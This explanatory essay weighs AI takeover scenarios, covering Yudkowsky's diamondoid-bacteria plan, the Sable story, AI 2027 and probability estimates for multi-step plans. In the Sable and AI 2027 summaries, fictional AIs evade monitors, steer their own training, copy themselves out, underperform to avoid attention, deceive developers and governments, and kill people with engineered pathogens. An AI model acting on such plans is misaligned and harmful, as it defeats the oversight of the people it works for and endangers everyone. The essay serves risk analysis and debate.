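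Errors in answer keys are a problem for anyone who uses tests to show that an AI lacks a dangerous ability. If five of the 50 answers in a key are wrong, an AI that answers every question correctly will score 90%, and the testers may conclude that it still makes mistakes. As an AI becomes more capable, a larger share of its apparent errors are actually errors in the key.

The physicists were able to settle the matter because they could redo the calculation, and they needed Astra's replies only to know where to look. Without a way to check, they would have had to choose between trusting their own judgment and trusting a machine that was usually better at the job.

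### Where there is no reliable check

Much of physics is like that. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a question worth asking. In their experience, current agents aren't good at making these choices. When asked for new problems, the agents concentrate on details that a physicist might find uninteresting, and when a question is too hard, they seldom switch to an easier one that is just as good. AI hadn't yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October. The researchers say they can't quantify these impressions, and they make no prediction about future systems.

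In November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI, published an 83-page theory of quantum gravity, which tries to reconcile quantum theory with Einstein's account of gravity. He developed several of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over some months. Faisal (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* that physicists disagree about whether the theory works. They can check the mathematics line by line, but no experiment can yet show whether the theory describes the real world.

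Someone who asks a very capable AI whether its successor will be safe, or whether a treaty will hold, is in much the same position as those physicists. People can check parts of the answer, such as a piece of code or a statistic, but they can't check the conclusion until they see what happens. An AI that wanted to mislead people could get every checkable part right, and its record in mathematics would make the rest of the answer more persuasive but no more reliable.

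## Detailed stories about superintelligence and the limits of intelligence

A story about how a superintelligence might take over the world is another thing that people can check only in parts. A chemist can judge whether one step is possible, but nobody can test the ending. Yudkowsky's best-known story of this kind appears in *AGI Ruin*, an essay from 2022:

1. The AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order.
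2. It bribes or persuades someone, who has no idea that an AI is involved, to mix the proteins in a beaker.
3. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds more advanced machines.
4. Those machines make "diamondoid bacteria", artificial microbes of a diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight and air.
5. The microbes spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

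Yudkowsky calls this plan his "lower-bound model", meaning that he can think of it himself and a much smarter agent would do at least as well. He doesn't predict that an AI would carry it out.

### What the lower-bound argument assumes

Let $H$ be the set of plans that people can think of, $S$ the set that a superintelligence can think of, and $p(x)$ the chance that plan $x$ would succeed if the superintelligence tried it. If $S$ includes everything in $H$ and the superintelligence picks its best plan, then

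$$\max_{x \in S} p(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in H} p(x)$$

This is true, but it isn't useful until someone shows that the right-hand side is well above zero. If every plan people have thought of is impossible, the argument proves only that the superintelligence's chance is at least zero. The superintelligence might still find a better plan, but there might be none to find, just as some chess positions have no winning move even for a champion.

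The argument also assumes that the AI is at least as good as people at every part of choosing and carrying out a plan. That is nearly true by definition for a superintelligence, but not for a real system with uneven abilities, as KataGo's blind spot in Go shows. The argument further assumes that the AI starts with what the story gives it, in this case internet access, money and enough time before anyone notices.

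Another problem with calling the story a lower bound is that no one, including Yudkowsky, can build the factory he describes in step 3. His bound therefore depends on an estimate of what physics allows, much as H. G. Wells's atomic bomb did in 1914. Wells turned out to be right, but readers in 1914 could not have known that from the novel alone.

### Could anyone build the microbes?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the idea in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with living things, which show that tiny machines can copy themselves. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and a population of them can double in less than a day. Every cell contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins by following genetic instructions.

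They then argue that engineers could do much better than nature. Forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond hold a folded protein in shape. Evolution uses such weak material partly because small random changes to a protein often still produce something that works, a tolerance that engineers don't need. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler analysed machines that would build rigid structures by placing atoms directly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that factories of this kind could double in number every hour.

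The critics mostly doubt the step from proteins to diamond. In a 2003 debate with Drexler, quoted in *Grey goo is unlikely*, the chemist Richard Smalley argued that controlling atoms this precisely would take "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes are proteins, and most work in water, which limits what they can make. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) reviewed the research on building diamond-like structures atom by atom, with help from a professor who had worked on it. titotal, a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale, doubted that an AI could quickly turn this work into a weapon.

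Another objection is that an AI couldn't produce a design through simulation alone. Exact calculations of chemical reactions are far too slow for large structures, so researchers use approximations and correct them against experiments. Yudkowsky often points out that critics doubted whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, before the program AlphaFold 2 largely did it. But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, and nobody has a similar collection for diamond machines.

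Yudkowsky and Soares reply that proteins already help build things that aren't protein, such as bone and wood, and could make the first tools for working with stronger materials. They also say that a thousand failed designs prove little, because engineers need only one that works. That is a good answer to the claim that the technology is impossible, but a weaker one to the claim that it would take decades.

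Algae don't settle the matter either, because they show only that something can copy itself using sunlight. The deadly microbes in the story must also be tough, airborne and able to act on a timer. Yudkowsky and Soares say this technology "isn't critical" to their book's argument. In the discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal likewise writes that the criticism covers one proposed method and was never a refutation of AI risk as a whole.

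### The Sable story

The book itself tells a slower story about Sable, an AI that belongs to a fictional company called Galvanic. The table follows the summary in SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares don't grade the steps by difficulty, and some of the judgments in the last column are debatable.

| What Sable does | Does it need superhuman ability? |
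|---|---|
| Develops a new way of thinking during a 16-hour test, so that Galvanic's monitors no longer recognise thoughts of escape | Not necessarily, since monitors can fail by accident |
| Repeats chosen thoughts while solving maths problems, so that its next round of training will strengthen them | Yes, because it must predict in detail how training will change it |
| Steals a copy of itself and gets 2,000 chips to run it on, by theft, fraud or blackmail | No, skilled criminals do similar things |
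| Replaces Galvanic's small public model with its own design, then uses millions of copies to earn money, make friends and influence lobbyists | No single copy does, but the numbers and coordination are beyond any human group |
| Sabotages rival AI companies | Not for each act, but probably for doing all of it undetected |
| Designs a virus that gives people 12 kinds of cancer | Probably |
| Provides individual cures, while robots replace the dead | Yes for the cures, but people supply the chips and factories |
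| Redesigns itself, then builds molecular machines in about a week | Yes |

Sable becomes a superintelligence only in the last row, three years after its escape. By then the human population is dwindling and Sable's copies run most of the machines. So most of the story is about an AI with a few superhuman skills and many workers. It has much in common with Karnofsky's argument about very large numbers of human-level AIs.

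Some of the harder steps can also be replaced. AI in Context made a 40-minute video of the story and explains its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the video, Sable thinks in words and runs as many separate copies, as current models do. It changes itself by ordinary retraining instead of planting thoughts for Galvanic to reinforce. This removes the step that most needed superhuman self-knowledge, though Sable still has to retrain itself without Galvanic noticing.

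In the book, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back to avoid attention. This detail is now dated, because internal Claude models have since helped to prove the hypothesis without holding back. At least in mathematics, real systems have reached the level Sable has at the start of the story, but this isn't evidence that they share its aims.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" because a faster one would have seemed less believable. They present only the ending as a prediction. They compare this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program that beats every human. Its opponents can't foresee its moves, but they can foresee that they will lose. This is Vingean uncertainty again, and it depends on the same conditions, including that the stronger player doesn't start from a hopeless position.

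### AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that reaches the same end by a different route. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AIs to speed up its own AI research. During 2027 its systems surpass the best human programmers and then the best researchers, and the company finds evidence that its newest AI is deceiving it.

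The scenario has two endings. In one, the company carries on because it fears a Chinese rival. Its next AI wins the trust of politicians, makes a secret deal with the Chinese AI and gets permission to build a robot economy. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. In the other ending, the company slows down and builds a safer system, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

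OpenBrain's AI doesn't have to escape or steal anything, because people keep giving it more power. It kills people only after it has robots to replace them, which avoids the collapse that made extinction so difficult in RAND's pathogen scenario. The first steps, which speed up research, take large numbers of AIs as skilled as expert programmers. Persuading two governments while hiding its goals, and then designing the weapons, would take superhuman skill.

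Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote a detailed forecast in 2021 of the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that post a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what happened. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By July, with more data, they put it closer to 75%.

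Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds sharply in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* concludes that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

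They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The new forecast depends heavily on one estimate, and METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors. But others are alarmed too. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano, who described a slow loss of control in 2019, now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

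All this evidence is about the first half of *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up AI research. It makes a very capable AI in 2028 much more likely. It doesn't show whether such an AI would want to kill people, or whether it would succeed in fooling two governments or getting its robots built in time.

### Five steps and ten routes

A story about superintelligence sounds like magic if it leaves out the steps, but critics can attack each step it includes. *On thinking about AI risks concretely* complains that people who warn about AI usually avoid saying exactly how it would kill anyone. When somebody suggests a method, such as nanobots, others explain why it is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *Why did you pick this setup?* that every detail is "an opportunity for that story to be wrong".

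The critics have arithmetic on their side. If a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole story has a chance of

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

or 17%. The usual reply is that there are many possible stories. If ten independent routes each have a 17% chance, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.7^5)^{10} \approx 0.84$$

or 84%. Yudkowsky and Soares have this in mind when they say in *Resources for Part II* that the outcome can be more predictable than the pathway.

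But the second figure depends on the word "independent". Suppose all ten routes share one step, such as hiding the AI's intentions from its developer, and that this step works with probability $s$. If it fails, every route fails with it. The other four steps of each route still have a 70% chance, so the total is

$$s \times \left[1 - (1 - 0.7^4)^{10}\right] \approx 0.94\,s$$

| Chance that the shared step works | Chance that at least one of ten routes works |
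|---|---|
| 70% | 66% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 10% | 9% |

Adding more routes barely raises the total probability, because the total can never exceed the probability of the shared step. If the routes shared all five steps, they would be a single route, and the total would fall back to 17%.

The Sable story and *AI 2027* look very different but share several steps. In both, an AI acquires goals that its makers didn't want, conceals them, keeps people from uniting against it, and gets enough robots to manage without human workers. Anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on those steps, and so should a critic who wants to argue that the total probability of one is lower, since objections to diamond microbes affect only the routes that use them.

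Even if the routes were independent, an AI might not be able to try all ten. If people shut it down after its first failure, it would have only one attempt, with a 17% chance of success unless it could tell beforehand which route would work. Much of the value of intelligence in these stories comes from helping the AI choose the right route or fail without anyone noticing.

Multiplying the chances of each step can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination might fail. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first three stages has usually shown a strength that makes the fourth easier, so the later chances should have been higher. Similarly, an AI that had already deceived its developer and robbed a bank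 would probably be good at the next step. Critics can also make any plan look less likely by dividing it into more steps, even though this doesn't make the plan harder. Twenty steps at 70% each give less than 0.1%.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers the same objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. He thinks that however people chain their assumptions, it is hard to avoid at least a 5–10% chance of disaster within a decade. That slightly overstates the difficulty, since five steps at 50% each give 3%, but nobody knows these numbers well enough to rely on the difference. A 3% chance of everyone dying would still be terrifying, though it would not support the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alexander puts his own estimate below 25%.

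### What no mind can predict

The chance that a step works depends partly on how much power an AI gets from being more intelligent. Jeffrey Heninger, then a researcher at the organisation AI Impacts, argued in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos limits what any mind can predict. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the result. If a measurement has an initial error $e_0$ and each step multiplies the error by $k$, then after $n$ steps the error is

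$$e_n = e_0 \, k^n$$

Suppose a ball is bouncing between pins, and any error in predicting its path grows tenfold with each bounce. A mind with measurements a billion times more accurate than ours could predict only nine more bounces. Weather forecasts have a similar problem, and meteorologists think detailed forecasts more than a few weeks ahead may be impossible however good the instruments are.

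So a superintelligence couldn't plan a takeover that depends on a precise chain of events in the lives of a thousand strangers. But it could choose a plan that doesn't depend on such details. The generals who prepared the invasion of Normandy couldn't know in April 1944 what the weather would be in June. They got the ships ready, postponed the landing by a day because of a storm, and went ahead once they had a forecast they could use.

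An AI that chose only plans of this kind would still have to keep watching and adjusting, which is harder to do in secret. In the Sable story, the virus gets out partly because a security monitor is distracted and some neighbours are playing the bagpipes. Sable doesn't have to foresee this, because it is trying to get into many laboratories at once, but each attempt is another chance for somebody to become suspicious.

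### Experiments and factories

A superintelligence might also have to wait for experiments. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use a shopping trip to explain the problem. If a trip takes three hours, two on horseback and one in the shop, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the total to 1.2 hours. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop. Likewise, if a research project needs nine years of thought and one year of waiting for results, infinitely fast thought would make it only ten times faster.

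They reply that thinking can replace much of the waiting. A clever researcher can notice that old data already contain the answer, run many tests at once, or design one bacterium that makes every drug on a list. When several theories remain, the researcher can build something that works whichever is true. They say engineers did this with the GPS satellites by programming them with two clocks, one that followed Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

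Another of their examples is Einstein's general theory of relativity. They say a good enough thinker had no need to wait for astronomers to test it on new data, which first happened in 1919. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, and it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't.

The history of that oddity suggests more caution. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier studied the irregular motion of Uranus and concluded that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Observers soon found Neptune almost exactly where he had said. In 1859 he used the same reasoning on Mercury and proposed another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Le Verrier was brilliant and had excellent data, but he still needed observers to check his predictions. A superintelligence might have thought of relativity too, but it would face many problems, especially in biology, where several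 explanations fit the existing data.

After the experiments, a superintelligence would still need to build factories. *The industrial explosion* estimates that with present physical technology and AI doing all the mental work, robots and the factories that build them could double in number about once a year. That would be extraordinarily fast for an economy, but going from a million robots to a billion would still take about ten years. Drexler's machines would double every hour. Starting from one machine weighing about a trillionth of a gram, as much as a bacterium, they would reach a million tonnes after 80 doublings, or a little over three days, if sunlight and raw materials lasted.

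The argument about nanotechnology matters mainly because it affects how much time people would have to respond. Without nanotechnology, an AI might need human workers for another decade and would have to keep them cooperative or ignorant all that time, whereas with it, people might have only a weekend. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests specifying what an AI can do and then estimating how long it would need to develop a given technology, and says that "almost nobody" is working on such estimates.

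### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad doubts that AIs could keep making themselves more intelligent at an accelerating rate. Good ideas tend to get harder to find. For example, keeping up the growth in the number of transistors on a chip has come to take about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also observes that in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady improvements in performance.

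Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose each improvement doubles the AIs' research output. If the next improvement is three times as hard, it takes one and a half times as long as the last one, and progress slows. If it is one and a half times as hard, it takes three-quarters as long, and progress accelerates. METR's estimate suggests that progress at one company is accelerating now, but we can't tell from a few months of data how long that will last before ideas, chips or experiments run short.

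Diminishing returns would also be less reassuring than they sound, because steady gains add up. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent scores 91% on average. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that a strong lead in one or two respects may be enough to win, citing the Spanish conquistadors. They expect speed to be one such lead, and estimate that existing transistors could run human-style thought roughly 10,000 times faster than a brain does. An AI whose intelligence leveled off near the human level might still have that advantage, though each day it spent waiting would be like 27 years for a person.

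### Whether institutions set the pace

Some researchers think AI's effects will be limited mainly by how quickly people and organisations change. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a new species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. For example, AI may make drug discovery much faster, but testing the drugs on patients will still take years unless regulators find better methods.

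They also doubt that AI is close to doing research by itself. AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. This gives some reason to doubt the November forecasts, though it describes current agents, and Lifland and colleagues are forecasting the next ones.

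Institutions are slow to change, which is a strong reason to expect the benefits of AI to arrive gradually. A hospital, for example, needs approval before it uses a new drug. This slowness offers much less protection against an AI that ignores the rules, just as the approval process doesn't stop a thief from stealing from the hospital. It can even help an attacker, such as when an institution takes months to install software fixes.

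Still, an AI that wanted to take over would need many things from the legal economy, including chips, electricity and robots. Every permit and delivery would slow it down and leave records. Both stories therefore give people a reason to hurry. In *AI 2027* it is competition with China, and in the Sable story it is a plague. Real institutions have hurried too. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, but American regulators authorised one for COVID-19 in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Kapoor and colleagues can take this as evidence that reform works, but an AI that could cause an emergency could also use that emergency to get past the delays that protect people.
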